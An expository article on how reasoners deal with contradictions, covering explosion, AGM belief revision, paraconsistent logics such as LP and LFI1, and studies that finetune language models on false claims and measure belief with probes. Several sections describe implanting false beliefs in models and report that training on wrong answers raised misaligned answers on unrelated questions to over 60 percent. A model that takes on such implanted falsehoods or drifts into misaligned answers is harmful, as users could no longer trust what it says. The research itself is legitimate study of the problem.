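# Containing Contradictions in AI Reasoners: Belief Revision, Paraconsistent Logic and Experiments on Language Models

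## What a contradiction can do to a reasoner, and what counts as a belief in a language model

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a single contradiction implies every sentence, a rule called explosion. People do not reason this way, since nearly everyone holds some conflicting beliefs and still manages everyday tasks such as catching trains and paying bills. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give conflicting answers without starting to produce nonsense. Logicians and philosophers have long studied how a reasoner can remove a contradiction or tolerate one. In much newer experiments, researchers give a language model a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, then look at what else in the model changes.

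A small example will serve for both. Suppose a clinic's notes contain four sentences, with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not":

- The drug is an opioid (a).
- If it is an opioid, it is addictive (a → b).
- It is not addictive (¬b).
- The clinic opens at nine (c).

The first three cannot all be true. The fourth has nothing to do with them. Yet the first three are enough to prove that the clinic does not open at nine:

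1. The drug is an opioid, and opioids of this kind are addictive, so it is addictive (b).
2. Since it is addictive, the longer sentence "it is addictive or the clinic does not open at nine" is true as well (b ∨ ¬c). Logicians call this step addition. An "or" sentence needs only one true side, so anything at all can go on the other.
3. But the notes also deny that it is addictive (¬b). That removes one side of the "or", so the other side must hold, and the clinic does not open at nine (¬c). This step is disjunctive syllogism, the ordinary reasoning by elimination that people use to find lost keys.

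Step 2 works for any subject, not just clinics, so the proof also holds with "Paris is in Peru" in the same slot. The notes therefore prove every sentence and its negation, which makes them useless because they rule nothing out.

Both rules look harmless, which is why the result has long bothered people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted explosion. William of Soissons found the argument above in the twelfth century, a school of logicians in Cologne rejected it in the fifteenth by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, and explosion became orthodox only towards the end of the nineteenth. The usual defence of explosion starts from the definition of a valid argument, which is one where no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes contradictory premises true,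 so any argument from them is valid.

That is a fine defence of a definition but useless advice to someone holding the four notes, and people who test language models have faced the same problem. Some items in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, have premises that contradict each other, so any answer follows from them in classical logic. The benchmark instead counts "Indeterminate" as correct, but its prompt has no instruction to use that label for conflicting premises. A wrong answer may therefore only show how the model interpreted the label.

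### Three ways to stop the proof

One can remove a belief, and removing any of the first three notes blocks the proof. Belief revision is the theory of how to accept new information and give up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. Logic alone does not determine which note to remove. The drug may be addictive after all, it may not be an opioid, or some opioids may not be addictive. Each of these repairs removes the contradiction but leaves the reasoner with different beliefs about the drug.

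One can also weaken the rules of inference to get a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The rule most often weakened is disjunctive syllogism. Step 3 uses "it is not addictive" to exclude "it is addictive", which doesn't work if the notes contain both. Some paraconsistent logics add a third truth value for such sentences. The practical case for these logics comes from databases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer that collects facts from several sources will often hold inconsistent ones, and no general algorithm can find every logical falsehood. Under classical rules, an undetected contradiction could generate a spurious answer to any query.

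One can also leave the beliefs and rules alone and keep the conflicting beliefs apart. The philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Yet he drew no absurd conclusions. He thought this was because his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations, but never all of them at once. In the clinic, the first two notes might be in the pharmacology folder and the third in a patient leaflet. The proof needs all three notes, so nobody will complete it if the folder and the leaflet are never open at the same time.

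Much formal theory assumes that an agent has one overall view of the world, not several fragments. This assumption underlies epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory, and *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* calls it the "Unified Picture". A common version represents the agent's view as the set of possible worlds the agent has not ruled out. For an agent with the first three notes that set is empty, so the theory offers the agent no useful guidance until one of the notes is removed.

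### Why a neural network is a different case

A neural network computes by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, multiplying them by numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well. The model contains no list of sentences and no procedure for applying addition and disjunctive syllogism to them. In logicians' terms, its beliefs are not closed under logic, which means it can believe some things without believing everything that follows from them. The model therefore doesn't automatically carry out the proof about the clinic, so it can give conflicting answers about the drug and still get the opening hours right.

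A language model also does not store its beliefs separately. The same weights produce its answers about the drug and the clinic, so changing them to alter one answer may disturb the other. A contradiction can therefore spread in two ways.

A contradiction can affect a model through its reasoning, among other routes. Current models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a chain can use "it is addictive" at one step and "it is not addictive" at a later one. This is close to the old worry about explosion, although the model would have to actually make the bad inference that classical logic permits.

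The other route is training, which has no counterpart in logic. Suppose a developer finetunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) so that it calls the drug an opioid. This may also change other answers directly. The model might now give the wrong opening hours without having inferred them from the claim about the drug. The meaning of two sentences doesn't show how much of the network they share, so only experiments can show how far such a change spreads.

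### Warranted propagation, collateral change and isolation

Suppose the model starts with three of the notes: that opioids of this kind are addictive, that this drug is not addictive, and that the clinic opens at nine. The developer then finetunes it to accept that the drug is an opioid.

Warranted propagation is a change in other beliefs that the new belief implies or makes more likely. If the new belief is that a drug is an opioid, the model also treats the drug as addictive, puts a warning on the label it drafts, and advises patients not to stop taking it abruptly. Collateral change is a change in beliefs on which the new belief has no bearing, such as when the clinic opens or whether ibuprofen is an opioid. In isolation, the model holds the new belief but does not change the beliefs that the new one bears on. It calls the drug an opioid when asked for its class, but still answers no when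 asked whether a patient could become dependent on it.

All of these occur in practice. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models by several methods. When they trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars also shifted. This is warranted propagation to a topic quite far from the original claim. Without precautions such as mixing ordinary web text into the training data, the model was too prone to bring up the implanted fact on unrelated queries. Methods that alter selected weights directly tended towards isolation, often implanting one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief.

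"Warranted" describes a relation between beliefs, whether or not they are true. The estimates about planets presumably got worse, but they were the ones that someone who believed in inverse-cube gravity ought to revise.

Sorting changes into these kinds is sometimes hard even in principle. Research on model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a specific fact, divides other facts into "entailed" and "neutral" ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that for many edits nobody can assign these labels. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. If it learns that an animal is a vertebrate, its confidence that the animal is venomous should change, but it is unclear by how much. The drug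 example has the same problem. A model could also restore consistency by concluding that some opioids are not addictive, but a test that looks only for "the drug is addictive" would record that as a failure to propagate the new fact.

### Three measures of belief

Telling these outcomes apart requires finding out what a model believes. The obvious way is to ask it. Slocum and colleagues also asked less directly. They had a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Written answers matter most to users, but they are easy to change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) observe in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then assert the opposite when playing Aristotle.

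A second measure is the probability the model gives to each answer option. A language model produces text piece by piece, and before each piece it computes a probability for every candidate. Researchers can ask a multiple-choice question, with (A) for "addictive" and (B) for "not addictive", and read the probabilities of the two letters. Unlike the chosen letter alone, these probabilities show whether a model that picks B gave it 51 percent or 99 percent.

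Truth probes go further in. While a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of intermediate results, its activations. The weights stay the same from one sentence to the next, while the activations depend on the sentence. A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from these activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement and fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

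p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + k))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and k are numbers fitted so that p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The researchers then apply the probe to a statement it was not fitted on, such as "the drug is addictive". To compare models, they rescale the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-way probe that sorts statements into belief, disbelief and suspended belief.

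The probe may not measure what the model believes. A probe finds whatever separates true from false statements in its training data, and Sturgeon and colleagues grant that this could be a related property, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. In the probe's favour, they cite earlier work in which such probes carried over to new kinds of statement. This evidence is somewhat limited, because true statements are probably also the more common ones on most subjects, so a probe that detected likelihood could carry over too.

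### When the measures disagree

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compare the three measures in *Knowingly Wrong*. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model with publicly available weights, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades from slightly wrong to absurd. On new questions from the same subjects, the models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct answer. The truth probe matched neither result, because the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could tell answers of that grade from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency, and it grew with the wrongness of the training data.

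The gap between a model's answers and a probe's scores can be wide even after much milder training. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer pairs written in the voice of a historical figure, and did this for each of 15 personas. When asked who they were, the models answered as the character 98.4 percent of the time. The probe's score for false statements the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a single kind of measure can give conflicting results. The inverse-cube model of Slocum and colleagues used its false law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified the law as an error when they asked it to criticise a text.

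Which of these is the belief? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose not to choose. They treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that every answer reflects imperfectly, infer z from some of a model's answers, and check whether it predicts the others. For a yes-or-no decision they assume

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β describe how the model responds to that particular question. With β positive, a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely, and α shifts the point at which the model tips over. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

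The predictions worked well for highly capable models. They scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores were much lower for weaker models. So "belief" is a useful description of strong models, at least on questions with two possible states of the world. Smolin and Wilder also note that people contradict themselves when someone reframes a question, so some inconsistency doesn't prove that a model lacks beliefs.

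Smolin and Wilder's result does not settle what to call the state of the models in *Knowingly Wrong*. They tested a range of models on ordinary decisions, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had trained theirs to assert things that the same models otherwise rated as false. For those trained models, a single z inferred from the written answers would probably mispredict the multiple-choice probabilities. Hase and colleagues even question whether models have editable beliefs at all. Most experiments don't need to settle that question. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests show, without claiming that a model literally holds beliefs. Anyone using the word this way has to name the measure each time, because a model can appear to accept a new claim in its written answers while a probe hardly detects it.

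### The safety question

Developers cannot be sure how far the effects of training will spread. A developer may want honesty to carry over from the training examples to every task a model does, and also want a false fact implanted for one test to affect nothing outside that test. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, with no harmful content in them, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent for the mildest errors to over 60 percent for the worst.

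Developers want some implanted beliefs and values to spread through a model and others to stay local. They need to know which ones will spread before they rely on the model.

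## Theory: removing contradictions by belief revision

Logicians studied a simpler version of this problem decades before anyone finetuned a language model. The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM and the models developed from it still form the core of the field.

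### Three operations and eight postulates

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains all its own logical consequences. Writing Cn(X) for everything that follows from the sentences in X, this means K = Cn(K). Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains ¬p, the result is every sentence, by explosion.
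- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that a drug is not addictive, first stop believing that it is addictive, then add the new belief. The second step has only one possible result. The first has many, and AGM does not pick one. It sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. Six are basic:

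- **Closure:** K * p = Cn(K * p). The reasoner believes everything that follows from its revised beliefs.
- **Success:** p ∈ K * p. It believes the new information.
- **Inclusion:** K * p ⊆ K + p. It believes nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new one together.
- **Vacuity:** if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p. Information that contradicts nothing removes nothing.
- **Consistency:** if p is consistent, so is K * p. In the reading of Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, however badly a new belief clashes with the old ones, it must not trivialise them as long as it could logically be true.
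- **Extensionality:** if p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q. The wording of the news makes no difference.

Two supplementary postulates deal with learning two things at once. Superexpansion requires K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q. Subexpansion requires the converse, (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q), whenever ¬q ∉ K * p. Together they make revising by "p and q" the same as revising by p and then adding q, provided q does not contradict K * p.

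The six basic postulates mainly constrain revision when the new sentence contradicts nothing the reasoner believes. In a conflict, K + p contains every sentence, so Inclusion rules nothing out, and Vacuity does not apply. The remaining four require only that the new beliefs be closed and consistent, include p, and not depend on p's wording. A reasoner could satisfy them by discarding all its earlier beliefs. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six, on their own, "much too permissive".

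Closure rules out one kind of isolation, because a reasoner that accepts "it is an opioid" and "if it is an opioid, it is addictive" must also accept "it is addictive". But none of the six basic postulates prevents a revision from also changing unrelated beliefs.

### Revising the clinic's notes

A more careful revision starts from a belief base, which lists only the beliefs held independently, not those that merely follow from others. Before anyone wrote that the drug was not addictive, the clinic's notes formed the base {a, a → b, c}, where a gives the drug's class, a → b is the rule about opioids and c gives the opening hours. A pharmacist who holds these beliefs now learns ¬b, that the drug is not addictive.

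1. Find what supports b. The only minimal subset that implies it is {a, a → b}. Neither sentence is enough alone, and c contributes nothing. Logicians call such a subset a kernel.
2. Find the largest subsets that do not imply b. There are two of these "remainders", {a, c} and {a → b, c}.
3. Choose between them. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A general law explains more than a single fact does, so the pharmacist keeps the rule about opioids and drops the claim about this drug.
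4. Add ¬b. The new base is {a → b, c, ¬b}.

The new base also implies ¬a, so the pharmacist now believes that the drug is not an opioid, which is warranted propagation. Someone more certain of the drug's class than of the rule would keep {a, c} in step 3 and give up the rule. Someone who could not decide could keep only what the two remainders share, which is {c}. All three would still believe that the clinic opens at nine, because c belongs to no kernel and removing it would not help resolve the contradiction.

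The method also works on a base that is already inconsistent. If the base contains all four notes, its smallest contradictory subset is {a, a → b, ¬b}. Removing one of these sentences restores consistency and again leaves c in place. An inconsistent belief set can't be repaired this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, so nobody can tell from it what the reasoner believed before.

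### The same revision on a belief set

Full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share. It kept c when applied to the base, but it loses c when applied to the belief set Cn({a, a → b, c}). Since the pharmacist believes b, the belief set also contains a sentence from the explosion proof, "it is addictive or the clinic does not open at nine", which is equivalent to c → b. Nobody would write that down, but in a belief set it has the same standing as c. The two together imply b, so no remainder can contain both. Some remainders keep c → b instead of c, so c is not in all of them.

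Any other old belief can be lost in the same way. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, states that in general, if K contains ¬p, full meet revision by p leaves exactly Cn({p}), the new sentence and its consequences. In Wassermann's example, someone who believes that Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil and that France has no king learns that the first belief is false, and gives up the belief about France as well.

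Choosing a single remainder of a belief set keeps too many beliefs. A person who corrected the mistake about Buenos Aires this way would also have to decide whether the moon is made of cheese, even if they had no view on it before. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore used a selection function to pick the best remainders and kept only the beliefs common to all of them. They proved that these "partial meet" operations are exactly the ones that satisfy the basic postulates.

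A well-chosen selection function can keep c even in a belief set. In terms of entrenchment, c survives contraction by b if the pharmacist holds "it is addictive or the clinic opens at nine" more firmly than "it is addictive". This ranking is natural for someone who learned the opening hours separately, but it has to encode information that the base already contained by listing the sentences separately.

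Two people can even hold the same beliefs and still revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets are the same. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

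The way a belief base stores beliefs can also cause unrelated ones to be lost. Suppose the clinic had written "the drug is an opioid and the clinic opens at nine" as one note, giving {a ∧ c, a → b}. A pharmacist who keeps the rule must then drop the entire note, including the opening hours. So whether a contradiction stays local depends on how the reasoner stores its beliefs as well as on their content. This matters for a language model, whose weights hold no list of separate sentences.

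### The dispute over recovery

Contraction has its own postulates, and the most disputed is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore every belief lost in the removal. This seems right for someone who stops believing there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. But it seems wrong for a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child at all. If a reliable source later says that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

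Merely derived sentences cause this problem too. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is logically committed to believing "if she had a child, she had a son". Recovery keeps that conditional even after the belief that supported it is gone. Partial meet contraction on a belief base does not satisfy Recovery, so the problem need not arise there. It has been harder to fix for belief sets. One proposal, severe withdrawal, has the odd effect that, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar can doubt where her car is while still believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she cannot doubt that Shakespeare wrote it while keeping her belief about where her car is.

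### Parikh's relevance postulate

In *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (1999), the computer scientist Rohit Parikh proposes a ban on changing beliefs unrelated to the new information. He observes that being wrong about where his children are should not affect his beliefs about an election in India. He formalizes this by saying that a belief set K splits when K = Cn({A, B}) and A and B share no basic sentences. His axiom P then requires that news stated entirely in A's vocabulary change only the A part. If someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, changing their mind about Susan should not affect their belief about Barbara. It could if they also believed that Barbara had made her money as Susan's agent.

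AGM does not imply this axiom. Parikh's counterexample is the "trivial update", which adds new information when it fits and otherwise discards every old belief. This is full meet revision under another name, and it satisfies both the basic and the supplementary postulates. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that the eight postulates hold exactly when the reasoner ranks worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit its current beliefs at the top, and responds to p by believing whatever is true in the most plausible worlds where p holds. The ranking can have just two levels, with every world outside the current beliefs tied at the bottom. When p contradicts its beliefs, a reasoner with that ranking has no grounds for preferring a world where the clinic still opens at nine.

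Parikh proved that some revisions satisfy both the basic postulates and axiom P. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson showed how to modify AGM operations so that they respect the axiom. In the clinic example, however, the belief set Cn({a, a → b, c}) is the same as Cn({a, b, c}), which splits into three subjects with one letter each. Axiom P therefore treats "it is an opioid" and "it is addictive" as unrelated. When the pharmacist revises by ¬b, the axiom requires keeping the belief that the drug is an opioid and giving up the rule, the opposite of what entrenchment recommended.

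Parikh allows a different choice of basic sentences, which can avoid this problem. If his children Vikram and Uma went to a film together, he can take "both are home or neither is" as basic and keep it when he finds Uma at home. But someone has to decide in advance which links between beliefs count as basic.

### Repeated revision

AGM describes one revision at a time. It puts few constraints on how a reasoner should re-rank the worlds afterwards, and therefore on how it should revise its beliefs the next time. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, retell an example by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Suppose we believe that a woman is smart and rich, and would keep either belief if the other proved false. We learn that she is not smart, then that she is smart after all. AGM allows us to stop believing that she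 is rich at that point, even though nothing we learned gives us a reason to.

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for learning p and then q:

- **DP1:** if q implies p, having learned p first makes no difference to the final beliefs.
- **DP2:** if q contradicts p, having learned p first also makes no difference.
- **DP3:** if learning q alone would lead to believing p, then learning p first does not undo this.
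- **DP4:** if learning q alone would not lead to believing ¬p, then learning p first does not cause it.

In terms of worlds, learning p preserves the order among the p-worlds and the order among the ¬p-worlds. It may change how p-worlds rank relative to ¬p-worlds, but only in favour of p.

DP2 is the controversial postulate. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, imagine someone who has no idea whether Alice or Bob went to a party, so all four possible worlds are equally plausible. A reliable source says that both went, which makes that world the most plausible and leaves the other three tied. Then the person learns that Alice stayed away. The two remaining worlds, one with Bob and one without him, are still tied, so the person also loses the belief that Bob went. However long the original report was, one correction can remove belief in all of it.

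To fix this, Delgrande and Jin propose revising by a set of separate sentences instead of one conjunction, so that the reasoner also accepts "if Alice didn't go, Bob still did". They grant that the case against DP2 is not clear-cut. Delgrande and Schaub go further in *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change*. Their method satisfies none of the four postulates, and they argue that it should not satisfy them.

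In the party example, DP2 also conflicts with Parikh's axiom P. After the first report, the beliefs split into one about Alice and one about Bob, so axiom P requires news about Alice to leave the belief about Bob unchanged, but DP2 requires giving that belief up. Aravanis and colleagues prove that no AGM revision function can satisfy both axiom P and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Anyone who grades a reasoner on both locality and repeated revision will therefore have to weaken one of the two standards.

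### Several agents, and news that something might be false

Dynamic epistemic logic represents an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds the agent considers possible, and an announcement deletes the worlds where it is false. If the announcement contradicts a belief, the standard update deletes every world in the set. For example, suppose Alice is sure that she locked her office, but trusts Bob when he says the door was open. The update causes explosion, because with no worlds left she believes every statement.

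In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) adapt the AGM postulates to a single model of many agents' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. They prove that a version of full meet revision satisfies all the adapted postulates. But when one agent receives news that conflicts with its beliefs, this operation also erases the other agents' beliefs about the world, so the postulates do not rule out this side effect. Thielscher and Son regard the operation as too drastic for practical use and develop a subtler one.

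In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) study the milder case where Bob says only that the door might be open. Alice should stop believing that it was locked without coming to believe that it was open. They prove that the usual method of re-ranking worlds by plausibility cannot produce this change in their example. If Alice had ruled out every world in which the door is open, their own method makes her consider all of them possible again. Under this method, Success and Inclusion hold for ordinary factual beliefs but not for all beliefs about beliefs, and Recovery fails in general.

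Adding back every world where a belief is false is the possible-worlds form of full meet contraction, and it has the known drawback of removing unrelated beliefs. If the model includes worlds where the door is open and the clinic opens at ten, Alice also loses any belief she had about the clinic's hours.

### Revision without classical logic

AGM is designed to avoid inconsistency because, in classical logic, inconsistent beliefs are trivial, meaning that they entail every sentence. In a paraconsistent logic, beliefs can be inconsistent without being trivial, so it is less obvious when a reasoner needs to revise them. According to Wassermann's survey, Newton da Costa and Otávio Bueno replace "inconsistent" with "trivial" throughout the postulates. A reasoner whose beliefs have become trivial can then either give some up or move to a weaker logic in which they are no longer trivial. Greg Restall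 and John Slaney keep AGM's revision postulates but drop Recovery for contraction, using a logic in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Graham Priest's proposal, meant to cover conceptual breakthroughs, satisfies none of the revision postulates.

*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) lets a reasoner mark certain sentences as consistent. Contraction cannot remove a marked sentence, so some beliefs are immune to correction, while others can coexist with their negations.

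Recovery is the main postulate that fails outside classical logic. Wassermann reports a theorem that every logic meeting three minimal conditions on consequence allows a contraction satisfying all the basic postulates except Recovery. In *General Belief Revision*, Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran extend revision beyond classical logic to almost any system that has sentences and a definition of which worlds make them true. They need one extra postulate, which is redundant in classical logic.

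### A standard for real reasoners?

No person or machine believes every consequence of its beliefs. Levi's answer to this problem, known as logical omniscience, was that a belief set describes what a reasoner is committed to believing, and that actual reasoners fall short. AGM is therefore a standard for reasoners, not a description of them. Meeting it can take a great deal of computation, since even in simple sentence logic the best reasoning procedures take exponential time in the worst case, as Delgrande and colleagues note. Parikh's splitting would help because it would let a reasoner revise only the affected part of its beliefs. But according to Wassermann, finding that part exactly can be as hard as the revision itself. Wassermann also describes a faster method that consults only beliefs within a few steps of the question, where two beliefs are linked if they share a basic sentence.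 This method can miss consequences, but those it finds do follow from the beliefs.

The success postulate also requires the reasoner to believe whatever it hears last, which is a strange demand if people may lie to it. Semi-revision first weighs new information against the old beliefs and may reject it. Makinson's screened revision protects a core set of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. A reasoner that rejects new information has wrongly kept an old belief only if the evidence was good enough to overturn it, and the logic does not determine whether it was.

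AGM also treats belief as all or nothing. A Bayesian reasoner instead gives each sentence a probability and, on learning ¬b, changes the probability of a to

P(a | ¬b) = P(¬b | a) · P(a) / P(¬b)

Suppose the pharmacist is 90 percent sure that the drug is an opioid, and thinks that 95 percent of such opioids but only 10 percent of other drugs are addictive. Then P(¬b) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, and learning that the drug is not addictive lowers the probability that it is an opioid from 0.9 to 0.045 / 0.135, or one third. The pharmacist does not have to choose between the fact and the rule. If the opening hours are independent of the drug, the probability of the pharmacist's belief about them does not change.

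This suits changes that make another belief more likely without implying it, and Hase and colleagues compared edited models with a Bayesian agent. The probabilities must still include the independence of the opening hours from the start. The method also fails in the case AGM was built for. A pharmacist who was certain of b gave ¬b a probability of zero, so updating on ¬b means dividing zero by zero. Logicians have used ideas from belief revision to extend probability theory to that case, but a manageable theory that handles both the logic and the probabilities of belief change has proved hard to build.

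## Theory: reasoning with contradictions left in place

Belief revision is little help to someone who can't tell which belief to give up. David Hume had this problem in 1740, when he wrote that he knew neither how to correct his former opinions nor how to make them consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logicians Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings, who point out that it would have been no good to tell Hume that if all his opinions were true, every sentence would be true, since he already knew that some of them had to be wrong. He needed a way to keep reasoning while he couldn't tell which ones.

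A pharmacist with the clinic's four notes may be stuck in the same way until the manufacturer answers the phone. Paraconsistent logics let her keep using the notes without first resolving the contradiction.

### The Logic of Paradox

The Logic of Paradox (LP) is one of the simplest of these logics. Florencio Asenjo proposed its three truth values in the 1950s, and Priest (1979) independently arrived at the same system in *The logic of paradox*. Classical logic gives every sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). LP adds a third value, ½, for a glut, a sentence evaluated as both true and false.

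| p | ¬p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 |

| p ∧ q | q = 1 | q = ½ | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| p = ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| p ∨ q | q = 1 | q = ½ | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| p = 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

An "and" sentence has the lower of its two parts' values, and an "or" sentence has the higher. A sentence holds if its value is 1 or ½. As in classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it holds under every assignment of values that makes all the premises hold, but here the values include ½.

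To apply LP to the clinic's notes, read "if it is an opioid, it is addictive" as "it is not an opioid, or it is addictive" (¬a ∨ b). Now let a = 1, b = ½ and c = 1:

- a has the value 1.
- ¬a ∨ b is the higher of 0 and ½, which is ½.
- ¬b is ½.
- c is 1.

All four notes hold, but "the clinic does not open at nine" (¬c) has the value 0, so it does not follow from them. The proof of explosion fails at its last step, disjunctive syllogism.

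LP blocks good inferences in the same way. Suppose the notes contained only a and ¬a ∨ b, which are consistent. Let a = ½ and b = 0. Then a and ¬a ∨ b both have the value ½ and hold, but b does not. So a pharmacist who uses LP can accept that the drug is an opioid and accept the rule about opioids, but cannot infer that the drug is addictive. Disjunctive syllogism fails in LP, and so does modus ponens, the step from "a" and "if a then b" to "b", when "if a then b" is read as ¬a ∨ b. LP prevents one kind of collateral change, but it causes isolation even when the notes are consistent.

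LP does locate the contradiction. Any assignment that makes the four notes hold gives a or b the value ½, so at least one of these two sentences is a glut, while c need not be.

### Tolerating a contradiction without believing it

The phrase "both true and false" sounds like a claim about the drug. Priest does think some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. The usual example is "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, because that is what it states. If it is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true.

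One can use LP without accepting this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes paraconsistency, which is a property of a consequence relation, from dialetheism, which is a view about truth. A logician can describe a model in which a contradiction holds without thinking that it holds in reality. The value ½ can also represent what a reasoner is committed to, as when one clerk has entered "addictive" in a database and another has entered "not addictive".

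A dialetheist seems to need a paraconsistent logic, since otherwise one true contradiction would make every sentence true. But people can generally use such a logic without believing that any contradiction is true. For example, a pharmacist can use it while being certain that one of the conflicting notes is a mistake.

### Marking sentences as consistent

LP rejects disjunctive syllogism everywhere to block it in a few bad cases. Logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, restore it where it is safe by adding an operator ∘, where ∘p means that p is consistent. In these logics, p and ¬p together do not imply every statement, but p, ¬p and ∘p together do.

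The logic LFI1 is LP with an operator of this kind. In LFI1, ∘p has the value 1 when p is 1 or 0, and the value 0 when p is ½. Suppose the pharmacist has checked the drug's class herself and adds ∘a to the notes:

1. The sentence a must hold and cannot be ½, so a = 1.
2. That makes ¬a equal to 0, so ¬a ∨ b holds only if b does. The conclusion "it is addictive" is back.
3. The notes still contain ¬b, so b must be ½.
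4. Nothing prevents c from being 1, so ¬c still does not follow.

The contradiction now affects only whether the drug is addictive. If she had marked b instead, b would have to be 0 and a would be the glut, so the contradiction would affect the drug's class. If she marks both, no assignment makes all the notes hold, so every sentence follows again. The operator therefore helps someone who already knows which of her beliefs are sound, but someone who doesn't may mark the wrong belief or too many.

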